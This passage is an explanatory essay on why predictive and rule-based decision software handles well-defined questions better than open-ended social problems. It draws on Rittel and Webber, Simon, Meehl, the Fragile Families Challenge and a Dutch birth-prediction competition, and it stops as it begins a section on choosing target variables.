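# Why AI systems built for clear-cut decisions struggle with open-ended social problems

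## Well-defined decisions and open-ended social problems

Governments and large organisations use software to make or guide decisions about individual people, such as whether to investigate a benefit claim, which pupils are likely to leave school early, or how much help with the rent a household should get. Each decision answers a fixed question by choosing from a fixed list of answers. The social problems behind these decisions are less well defined. People disagree about what poverty or crime consists of, nobody can list everything a government might do about it, and no test will show that the work is finished. Planners, designers and computer scientists have argued since the early 1970s about how fundamental this difference is. The answer matters to any agency that buys such software hoping to reduce poverty or crime, because the software only sorts claims or scores people.

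### Two kinds of decision software

A predictive decision system is software that uses past data to estimate an outcome for a person. An organisation then uses the estimate to make or guide a decision about that person. Stoimenova and Price (2020) describe an example in *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence*. In 2018, Ryen White and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Duke University reported a first attempt at a screening test for Parkinson's disease based on how people use the search engine Bing. The test uses logs covering a long period, which show how often a person searches for symptoms, how fast and in which direction the cursor moves, whether it trembles, and which risk factors are present.

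Most systems of this type are developed and used in much the same way. Developers gather records of people whose outcome they already know. A learning program adjusts a formula to separate, as well as it can, the people who had the outcome from those who did not. The developers then test the formula on records that were not used to adjust it. After that, the system can take a new person's data and produce a score, often a probability. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system triggers an action, such as suggesting that the person see a doctor.

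A rule-based system applies written rules to recorded facts and learns nothing from data. Suppose a city pays 200 a month to any household that earns less than 1,500 and pays more than 600 in rent. The program compares the household's income and rent with these limits and outputs a payment or a refusal. A household that earns 1,400 and pays 700 in rent gets the money, but it would not if it earned 1,510. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973) calls the building block of such programs a production. It has a condition part that tests for some feature and an action part that supplies the response. In his chess example, the condition is a pattern of pieces and the action is a move worth considering.

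Anyone can read and dispute the city's rule, whereas the formula behind a Parkinson's score was derived from the records rather than written by a person. Yet both programs need a well-defined problem before they can run, meaning one with a stated goal, a known set of permitted moves and an agreed test of success.

### Ten properties of a wicked problem

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber taught design and planning at the University of California, Berkeley, while Americans were protesting against police conduct, welfare agencies and the routes of new highways. Rittel had worked on systematic, engineering-style planning methods before turning against them. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) offered planners an explanation of why their expertise kept failing. They argued that science had developed by solving "tame" problems, while social policy deals with "wicked"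 ones, so the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". They used "wicked" to mean tricky or malignant, not immoral. "Open-ended" is a calmer word for the same thing. They listed ten properties of such problems, which fall fairly naturally into four groups.

An open-ended problem has no definitive formulation. Rittel and Webber use poverty as an example. Poverty partly means low income, which might come from a weak regional economy or from workers' lack of skills. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem lies somewhere in the schools, and one has to ask where. Or the cause may be poor health, which shifts the search to the health services. Every answer to "what is the problem?" already contains a proposal about what to do. Two more of the ten properties are relevant here. Any wicked problem can be regarded as a symptom of another, and the explanation people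 choose determines the kind of remedy they look for. Street crime shows both. People variously blame it on too few police, too many police, weak laws, guns or a lack of opportunity. Each explanation points to a policy, and no procedure picks out the correct one. Pérez-Ortiz (2026) points out in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered* that a machine-learning project runs in the opposite order, with developers specifying the inputs, the outputs and the measure of error before they optimise.

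Wicked problems also have no complete list of possible solutions, whereas a chess player has a finite set of legal moves. For street crime, Rittel and Webber suggest disarming the police, repealing the laws that make certain acts criminal, and giving free loot to would-be thieves to reduce their reason to steal. The last suggestion is a joke, but it illustrates that planners can rely only on judgement to decide which ideas to consider. Past cases are of limited help because every wicked problem is "essentially unique". Even if a city planning an underground railway closely resembles San Francisco, its planners would be unwise to copy San Francisco's solution.

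Open-ended problems also lack a stopping rule and a final test. Someone solving an equation knows when it is done, but a planner stops when money, time or patience runs out. People judge the result good or bad according to their interests and values, rather than true or false. The consequences continue for years, and a harm may outweigh the benefit long after everyone has stopped measuring. A developer can test a model on records set aside for that purpose, but there is no comparable test for a housing policy.

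The last group of properties concerns trial and error. A chess player can lose and start again without harming anyone, but a city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it away. This is why the tenth property says that the planner has "no right to be wrong." Planners are responsible for what their mistakes do to people, whereas scientists may propose hypotheses that fail.

Rittel and Webber's most useful remark for judging decision software is about optimisation. An optimisation model searches for the best option, and to do so it needs a solution space (the options it may consider), a set of constraints, and a measure of performance that ranks the options. They observe that setting up the solution space and constructing the measure is the wicked part of the job, and very likely matters more than the search.

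Take a police force with 100 patrol hours a night that wants to minimise reported robberies. A program can divide the hours among the districts, and may do it better than any sergeant. By then, however, somebody has decided that patrols are the means, rather than street lighting or summer jobs. Somebody has decided to count reported robberies, which leaves out both fear and the robberies that nobody reports. And somebody has given no weight to the annoyance or worse of the residents whom the patrols will stop. The program's answer is the best one relative to those decisions, and the program contributed nothing to them. (Rittel's own remedy was to treat planning as an argument among the people concerned.)

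### From a tame prediction to a social setting

Machine learning came into this discussion much later. Stoimenova and Price, who write as design researchers, argue that programs that find patterns in past data and predict new data inherently solve tame problems. Such problems have a list of possible solutions, clear rules, and answers that are true or false. The output is often a probability, but developers can at least compare each past prediction with a recorded outcome. Stoimenova and Price also argue that when the solution to a tame problem goes into a social setting, it raises questions that have no list of answers.

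White's team asked whether a program could pick out people who may have Parkinson's disease. A home test also raises questions about how people learn their results, what role remains for doctors when the diagnosis happens elsewhere, who connects people to the health service, and what help their families need. Stoimenova and Price note that a false diagnosis could cause serious distress, and so could a correct one delivered insensitively. Better accuracy reduces the number of false diagnoses but does not answer the other questions.

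This argument rests on examples, and the main one was still in testing, so they predicted the distress but did not observe it. They also overstate their case when they call every solution to the Parkinson's problem a "one-shot operation", because a health service can offer a screening test to a few hundred volunteers, follow them up and drop the test if it does harm. Still, their order of events seems right. A team can completely solve the prediction problem by its own standard and have done very little to decide how anyone should use the prediction.

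The 2020 paper described existing AI as "narrow", bound to one field and incapable of tasks outside its programmed scope, and treated anything more general as speculation. That description no longer fits AI in general, because large language models answer in free text and take on tasks that nobody listed in advance. It is still a fair description of software that gives each person a score for one outcome.

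### The case that solvers create the structure

Simon's article came out in the same year as Rittel and Webber's and argued in the opposite direction. He asked whether "ill structured" problems lie beyond the methods of artificial intelligence, and began by listing six characteristics of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent all the moves. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it may acquire along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the solver predicts the effects of its actions with complete accuracy. Sixth, all of this takes only a practicable amount of computing.

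Hardly any problem is completely well structured. In chess, every position has a best move in principle, but nobody can compute it in practice. A program instead maximises an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose. The opponent then replies, often unexpectedly, and the player faces a new problem. Simon describes chess as well structured "in the small", over a single move, and ill structured "in the large", over a whole game. He even says that all problems start out ill structured and become well structured as they are prepared for a solver.

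That is very close to the remark about optimisation, but Simon disagrees with Rittel and Webber about what follows from it. Rittel and Webber think scientific method cannot reach the preparation. Simon regards the preparation as more ordinary problem-solving, and his example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with only a family, a budget and a site. There is no test yet for a good house, and no one could list all the possible materials (he mentions ice and camel hides). But "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind roofing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind a heating system. The architect now has a numerical problem, which is to keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. At each moment the architect is working on something well structured, while continuing to get new requirements from memory,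 reference books and specialists. Simon argued that a machine could work the same way, by alternating between a problem-solver and a store of knowledge that changes the problem as it goes.

Chess programs have since supported his view, as they now beat every human player and still rely on approximation. The lack of a complete structure therefore doesn't prove that a machine must fail, and Rittel and Webber are the wrong source for that conclusion.

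Simon warns that dividing a problem into parts tends to obscure the links between them. An architect's later decision may undo an earlier one, and the finished house may violate a requirement that an early draft met, perhaps without the architect noticing. He adds that solvers fit new information into the formats they already have, which tends to preserve the existing formulation of the problem. Both warnings apply almost unchanged to public agencies. An agency that splits poverty into housing claims, school attendance and job placement gets three manageable tasks, but may never notice that a rule in one office causes the trouble in another.

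Dividing a problem into parts, as the architect does, helps with complexity but doesn't resolve disagreements about what people want. The architect has a client who can settle such questions. In Simon's second example, the design of a British battleship, some fourteen departments have conflicting requirements, but they meet, agree on compromises and send the result to a Board for approval. Everyone accepts that the Board may decide, and everyone wants a ship that can fight. With street crime, a government may have the legal power to decide, but residents who thought the policy wrong will still think so, quite possibly with good reason.

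### A matter of degree

Later critics challenged the concept itself. Among the harshest are the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2025) in *De lömska lömska problemen*, whose case appears in English in the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*. They object partly that the concept is vague, since all social problems are wicked or almost none are, depending on how one reads the ten properties. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (Peters and Tarpey, 2019) gives this some support. It surveyed policy experts about actual problems and found few, if any, that they thought had all the attributes, although single attributes still helped in understanding particular cases. The survey measured experts' perceptions, and a problem with six of the ten properties could still be very hard. But the results do count against using the list as a checklist that a problem either passes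 or fails.

Arrhenius and Roussos also object that the concept rests on an outdated picture of science. Natural scientists also face questions that are hard to define and test, and social scientists have learned a great deal since 1973. They cite Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty. Those experiments seriously weaken the claim that no one can learn by trial, and the "bound to fail" claim. They weaken the claim about formulation less. An experiment can show that a certain measure raises school attendance in certain villages, but someone must first choose attendance as the goal, just as someone must choose a goal for an optimisation model. The two philosophers grant that templates and simple rules do not easily solve complex problems.

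If wickedness comes in degrees, one can try to grade it. *Wicked and less wicked problems* (Alford and Head, 2017) was an early proposal to do so, and a 2021 digest by ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, lays out its grid. One axis is whether decision-makers know both the problem and the solution, only the problem, or neither. The other is whether the people involved share knowledge and interests, agree but each hold part of the knowledge, or are divided in both knowledge and interests. The nine resulting cells range from tame to very wicked. Alford and Head also want to judge success more modestly, by progress or better management rather than by a "solution".

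Two proposals from 2026 classify problems by similar pairs of criteria. Pérez-Ortiz grades a problem by how many of the ten properties hold and, borrowing an older scheme, by how well people understand cause and effect and how far they agree on goals. Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, whose typology appears in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), use the complexity of the system and the divergence among its stakeholders. They want a finer scale because the label "wicked" signals difficulty without explaining it, as TNO's *Beyond 'wicked problems'* (2026) puts it. The two pairs of criteria are not identical, but the examples correspond closely enough to compare.

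| System or its causes | Goals | Example from Pérez-Ortiz | Pandemic example from ANZSOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manageable | Shared | Turning wind turbines to get the most energy | Food deliveries to vulnerable people in lockdown |
| Hard to understand | Shared | Predicting how a restored coral reef will respond | Allocating hospital resources |
| Manageable | Disputed | Camera monitoring and patrol planning against poachers | Rules on remote work |
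| Hard to understand | Disputed | AI-guided farming for sustainable food | Protecting mental health during the pandemic |

The poaching case shows a limit of decision software. The cameras work as intended, and the causal pathways are well documented. But the cameras also photograph the people who live there, so monitoring meant to protect wildlife can become surveillance of local communities. A more accurate detector would not solve this, because the problem is whose interests the design serves.

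Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, think disagreement of this kind almost entirely explains why social problems are hard. They replace the concept of wicked problems with "problematicity", which they define as the distance, mainly political, between the people who inquire into a problem. A problem stays highly problematic only while those people remain too far apart to reach even partial answers. Practitioners make progress by closing some sub-questions and opening others. On their account, a problem can become more tractable without anyone learning a new fact, because the parties have moved closer together. This improves on the list of ten, but it seems to understate the role of ignorance, because people who agree entirely on saving a coral reef may still not know how to do it.

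*Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* disagrees, arguing that "wicked" and "tame" name types of difficulty rather than degrees, and that the difficulty arises in how people perceive and respond to a problem. But it agrees with the critics that a problem's domain does not determine whether it is wicked or tame. Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, reach the same conclusion from disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing, where scientific information is plentiful but more of it has not been enough to settle the disagreement.

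### What remains of the distinction

Problems therefore can't be divided cleanly into technical and social ones, and analysis can help even with those usually called social. The distinction applies better to individual questions than to whole fields. The city's rent payment, for example, raises three different kinds of question within one office. Whether a household with an income of 1,400 qualifies is a well-defined question that software can answer. Whether the payment keeps families from losing their homes is a question about cause and effect, which a careful study might settle. Whether 1,500 is a fair limit is a dispute about values, which a study can inform but not settle.

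The remark about optimisation also still holds. Simon, the strongest critic of the pessimism around it, agrees with its core point that somebody has to prepare a problem before a program can work on it. That person answers some open-ended questions in the process, often without noticing. For example, someone who builds a program to rank pupils by their risk of dropping out, using their marks and absences, has treated dropping out as a problem with the pupil. If the cause in one district is a bus timetable that makes the older children late every morning, the program may still rank the pupils very accurately, but making it more accurate will not reveal the timetable.

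## When statistical rules beat human judgement, and how well they predict lives

A predictive decision system should be compared with the people who would otherwise make the prediction. A program that ranks pupils by their risk of dropping out may miss the late bus, but so may a head teacher who ranks them from experience. Researchers have compared statistical rules with human judgement since the 1920s, and on the whole the people have predicted less accurately.

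### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl came to psychology through Freud's school, which looks for the causes of patients' troubles in their own histories. He then studied at Minnesota under behaviourists, who wanted measurements and general laws. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he tried to work out where each approach belongs. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates his argument in modern terms. Meehl was interested in practical questions, such as whether an applicant will do well at law school or whether a prisoner will reoffend if paroled.

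Meehl considered only questions with a short list of possible outcomes, and he gave the clinician and the statistical rule the same information. The clinician combines it informally and can't fully explain how. The rule bases its prediction on how often the outcome occurred among earlier people with similar records. Even an interviewer's impression can go into the rule if somebody records it in a machine-readable form. Meehl was therefore comparing two ways of combining information, regardless of who had collected it. He concluded that the statistical way would never be less accurate.

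Many psychologists thought this was wrong in principle. Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life, and causation in psychology is "always personal and never actuarial". The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to the same complaint from doctors in 1952. If every patient were unique, he said, a doctor's experience would be worthless as well, because experience consists of what happened to earlier patients.

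The oldest study that Meehl found came from the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess chose 21 factors, including a parolee's age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He gave each man a point for every factor in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

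In his 1928 report, Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using 1,000 men who had appeared before the board. When predicting that a man would keep his parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time, the second 80%, and the score, with a cut-off of ten points, 86%. For predicted violations, the figures were 30%, 51% and 51%. The score therefore roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction, but neither psychiatrist matched it on both. The score also classified every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say "uncertain".

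Later reviews found the same pattern across many more studies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled research on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical rules were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. In Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons, the rule was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favoured the clinician.

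Formulas and experts tied in a large share of the comparisons in both reviews, so it is slightly more accurate to say that experts hardly ever beat formulas than that formulas beat experts. That may be reason enough for an agency on a budget to use a formula, since adding up 21 points costs much less than paying a psychiatrist for an afternoon.

### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition, and his derivation is short enough to follow in full. Each person $i$ has a record $x_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster sees only the record and gives a prediction $p_i$. A scoring function $S(p, y)$, which everyone has agreed in advance, turns each prediction and outcome into a penalty. The forecaster's result is the average penalty over all $N$ people:

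$$S_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S(p_i, y_i)$$

Two people with identical records must get the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. So we can sort everyone into groups that share a record. Suppose the group with record $x$ has $n_x$ members, and the outcome occurred for a share $q_x$ of them. The same average is then

$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

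Each bracket concerns a single group, so the forecaster can minimise the brackets one at a time. The only fact about the people in a bracket is $q_x$, the rate at which the outcome occurred in that group. The best prediction for a group therefore depends only on its outcome rate and the scoring function.

The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts stated as probabilities, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose 30% of a group reoffend. A forecaster who predicts 0.3 for everyone gets a penalty of $0.7^2 = 0.49$ for each person who reoffends and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for each person who doesn't, which averages $0.3 \times 0.49 + 0.7 \times 0.09 = 0.21$. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an average of 0.25, and predicting 0 gives 0.30. In general, if the reoffending rate is $q$, the average penalty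 is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when the prediction equals the rate. The second term, 0.21 here, remains however good the forecaster is.

A clinician who reads the same files might feel more hopeful about some of these people than about others, and give half of them 0.1 and the other half 0.5. If 30% of each half go on to reoffend, the clinician's average prediction is exactly right, but the average penalty is 0.25 because the hunches added only noise. If the hunches reflected something real, such as a job waiting outside, someone could add it to the record and the rule could use it too.

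Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people have chosen the measure, the best procedure follows mechanically. A different measure can produce a different procedure from the same facts. If the measure counts only right and wrong answers, the best prediction for everyone in the group is "will not reoffend", which is right 70% of the time but identifies no reoffenders. Rittel and Webber thought constructing the measure was the wicked part of an optimisation problem.

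The derivation gives the best rule only for someone who already knows the outcome rates. A working rule has to estimate them from past cases, and Recht lists several ways this goes wrong, including missing data, uninformative records and a population that changes faster than anyone updates the rule. A badly estimated rule can therefore lose to a good clinician. The reviews still matter because they show that this rarely happened in the studies.

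Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to statistical rules. Suppose a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to almost zero, but the table doesn't account for it. Meehl accepted that clinicians may be good at noticing such exceptions, but said someone should count how often they are right when they act on them. If an official departs from a yes-or-no rule 50 times and is right 20 times, the agency would have done better by following the rule. An agency today can keep the same count for officials who override its risk scores. However, the count needs a fair number of cases, and exceptions like the broken leg are rare, so it can help assess an official's overrides as a group but not whether any one of them was wise.

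Statistical rules have this advantage only when the problem is well defined. If a school district asks what it should do about pupils who leave early, parents, teachers and taxpayers will not agree on how to penalise mistakes, so there is no average to minimise and the result doesn't favour the formula or the expert. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he complained for decades about readers who thought he wanted to abolish clinicians. Recht adds that planners judge decisions by their average outcome, while a person seeking parole cares about their own case.

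### Thousands of variables, six outcomes

A rule can predict better than a psychiatrist and still predict poorly. About half of the men Burgess's score marked as likely violators did not violate their parole. The most thorough attempt to find out how well the best rule can predict was the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, a competition that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They had many teams work on the same data so that nobody could blame a poor result on one team's choice of method.

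The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. They also spoke to teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. They had to predict six things at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), whether the household had suffered eviction or material hardship, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could train their models on the answers for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the other half for scoring. In total, 160 teams submitted valid entries.

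The organisers reported accuracy as $R^2$, which compares a model with a baseline that predicts the average for everyone. It is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the baseline's. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average squared error is called the Brier score. If 30% of a population reoffend, predicting 0.3 for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21, and a model with an $R^2$ of 0.05 gives about 0.20.

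The best entries reached an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a four-variable model an expert built from the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus the outcome itself (or a close proxy) at age nine. Many entries did worse than that model. The teams used very different techniques, but for every outcome the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades, and for the same families, those that had an eviction or a job loss.

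Salganik and colleagues stressed that their results came from one setting, with six outcomes and a particular group of families. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether those six outcomes were unusually hard to predict by using the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. These included honours courses, drug dealing and how often the child ate breakfast. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, selected the best on one part of the data and tested it on another.

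The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model was no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes change slowly or are largely fixed by biology. The median $R^2$ was 0.11 for outcomes about parents alone and 0.02 for outcomes about the teenager alone.

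To measure what the more complex methods had added, Cantrell and colleagues also fitted a one-variable model for every outcome, using whichever variable had the strongest linear association with it. They then subtracted this model's $R^2$ from that of the winning model. The median gain was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06. Height at first looked like an exception, with a gain of 0.29, because the simple model used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine, the two-variable model's $R^2$ reached 0.62, the same as the winning model's.

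This is strong evidence about that survey but weaker evidence about prediction in general, because it comes from the same families as the Challenge and so far from only half of them. Cantrell and colleagues list further limits. They predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often look ahead by weeks or months. Government files cover far more people than a survey does but usually hold less information about each. The researchers used standard methods and did not test language models or newer systems such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance to work on many kinds of data table. Their test was too easy in one respect, because an agency's model has to predict for later years, when the old patterns may no longer hold.

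### Births in the Netherlands

A Dutch competition removed one of these limits, the small number of people. *Births are difficult to predict…* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a national survey, while others used the country's population registers, which cover taxes, jobs, benefits, housing and family ties, in most cases back to the mid-1990s. Births are convenient to predict because they are easy to define and rarely recorded incorrectly.

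The organisers scored the models by F1, which suits events that happen to a minority. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision ($P$) is the share of the model's picks who had a child, and recall ($R$) is the share of those who had a child that the model picked. F1 is low whenever either is low, so a model can't score well by picking everybody or only a few certain cases.

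| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Simulated ceiling for F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

Out of 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model predicted that about 175 would, and about 96 of those did. It performed far better than a model using only basic facts such as age, partnership and existing children, but its predictions would be a poor basis for decisions about a particular couple.

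The survey's advantage looks larger in the table than it is, because F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes. When Sivak and colleagues gave the survey data the same share of births as the registers, its F1 fell to 0.63, which is hard to tell apart from the registers' 0.59 with so few people in the test set. But when they ran both models on the same survey respondents, the survey model made smaller errors. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child, a question the registers lack even though they cover a whole population for decades. A model based on that answer alone reached 0.64, and only 38% of the entries beat it.

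### Chance, missing facts and weak methods

Forecasts like these can fail because the event involves chance, because the data lack something important, or because the method uses the data poorly. An agency would respond differently to each cause. A better method is worth buying only if the current one uses the data poorly, and neither better methods nor more data will remove the errors due to chance.

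*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides expected squared error into two parts. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. For yes-or-no outcomes, these are the two parts of the Brier penalty above, $q(1-q)$ and $(p-q)^2$. A better method can't reduce irreducible error, but the name is slightly misleading because a better record can, if it separates people who looked the same before.

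To find out why the predictions were wrong, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study, oversampling children whose grades were much higher or lower than the Challenge's best model had predicted. The person leading each interview didn't know how the child had done. Bella had a settled early childhood with two working parents. After the last survey that competitors could use, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella's schoolwork collapsed. Charles's predicted grade average was 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75 for a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.

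In other cases the relevant facts already existed when the children were nine, but the survey missed them or recorded them too crudely. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents gave her an address in a better school's area. She averaged 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. At nine, Hennessey told the interviewer that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. She averaged 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71.

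These explanations were made after the event, and another girl might have lost her father and kept up her grades. We can't tell from them how much of the error each cause accounts for. But they suggest that Allport was partly right. The causes were personal, and some of them hadn't happened yet when the forecasters made their predictions. Allport had made an exception for "environmental accidents", and such accidents mattered a good deal in these families. But a clinician couldn't have foreseen the death of Bella's father either.

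Adding variables reduces irreducible error, but it also gives the model more to learn. Lundberg and colleagues note that if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be $2^{12942}$ possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a model restricted to 1,000 variables and their pairwise combinations has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the Challenge provided 2,121 training families. The 160 teams may therefore have made similar predictions because nothing more was predictable, or because they all had too few cases to learn from. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives this as one of its main reasons for rejecting the claim that the Challenge proved life outcomes inherently unpredictable.

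The Dutch results help to distinguish between these explanations. With the registers, performance hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, so a shortage of people was not the main problem. More sophisticated methods didn't help either. The winning model used an established technique that combines many decision trees and scored 0.59, while a neural network trained on life histories and a large language model adapted to the same data each scored 0.57. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Information does seem to have been missing, since adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available.

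Sivak and colleagues also estimated the role of chance. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child within three years influenced births. Everyone who had a partner and wanted a child began trying at once. Chance determined the month of conception, whether the pregnancy lasted, and whether contraception failed. A model given all three facts about everyone still had an F1 below 1. Its score was highest when contraceptive failure caused 1% of births and lowest when it caused 17%, the estimated share of unplanned births in the Netherlands. The table gives the range between these two scores.

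The best real models perform well below that ceiling, so biological luck explains only part of their error. The rest may come from missing information, weak methods or other kinds of luck, such as a job loss or a separation. Because the simulation left out these other kinds of luck, Sivak and colleagues think they have probably underestimated chance, although better medical knowledge might make some of what they treated as luck predictable.

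### Where prediction works better

Some predictions of life outcomes score higher. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the Challenge concerned teenagers, at a volatile age, from families poorer than the American average. They cite a study of people in their forties that reached an $R^2$ of 0.53 for hourly wages, though it still found total income and employment status hard to predict. Short-range school forecasts can also do well, and Wisconsin's dropout warning system ranks pupils accurately. Lundberg and colleagues expect good predictions when the horizon is very short or when an earlier value of the same outcome is a good guide, as with height. They consider both cases exceptions among the predictions that matter for policy.

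Language models have produced some of the more promising recent results. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) states its main finding in its title, based on essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The study covers only that cohort, whose schooling may have little in common with that of pupils today, and it does not establish which features of the essays make the predictions possible.

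Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) report a larger improvement in *LifeSentence*. They further trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey, written out as dated events such as a marriage or a diagnosis. Given a life up to some point, the model had to predict the next event and the age at which it would happen. It got both right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. Its lead was much smaller for the type of event alone, at 61.6% against 58.2%, so most of the gain comes from predicting the timing. Some of the sequences are also fairly rigid. For example, someone who starts military service will nearly always finish it next.

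LifeSentence is the clearest sign so far that newer methods can extract more from the same kind of record. It doesn't contradict the results of Cantrell and colleagues, because predicting the next event in a life is a different task from predicting a grade average six years ahead. Nobody has yet run the model on their 484 outcomes. In the Dutch competition, which tested a language model and conventional methods on the same task over three years, the language model had no advantage.

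A model can predict poorly and still do better than human judgement. The competitions compared models with averages and simpler models, so they don't show how well a teacher or social worker would have predicted the same outcomes. Meehl's evidence suggests that someone working from the same file would rarely have done better. Even rough forecasts can make a large difference. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by 40% and narrow racial disparities, without increasing crime. This is a projection, and no court has tested it by handing the decisions to a model.

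A low $R^2$ can hide a useful ranking, particularly when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* makes the related point that the Challenge's $R^2$ values are hard to compare between outcomes, because 21% of the carers in the training data had lost a job but only 6% of the households had been evicted. Suppose that 60 out of 1,000 families will face eviction, and that a model flags 200 families, including 30 of those 60. The model's $R^2$ is only about 0.04, yet a family on its list is four times as likely to face eviction as a family off it, and the list includes half of the families who will face eviction. The other 170 families on the list will keep their homes. They lose very little if the city uses the list to offer free legal advice, but landlords who use it to turn tenants away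 do serious harm.

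## Choosing what the system predicts

In the prediction competitions, the organisers chose the outcomes that the teams had to predict. An agency that wants a predictive decision system has to choose for itself which recorded quantity the model will learn to predict. If the agency chooses badly, the model may predict that quantity very well and still not provide the information the agency wanted.

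### From an aim to a column of data

Data scientists call this work problem formulation. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines it as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task, and gives the example of a bank that judges "creditworthiness" by predicting missed loan payments. Creditworthiness is the construct, the quality that the bank cares about but that nobody can observe directly. A missed payment is the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict as a proxy, or stand-in, for the construct.

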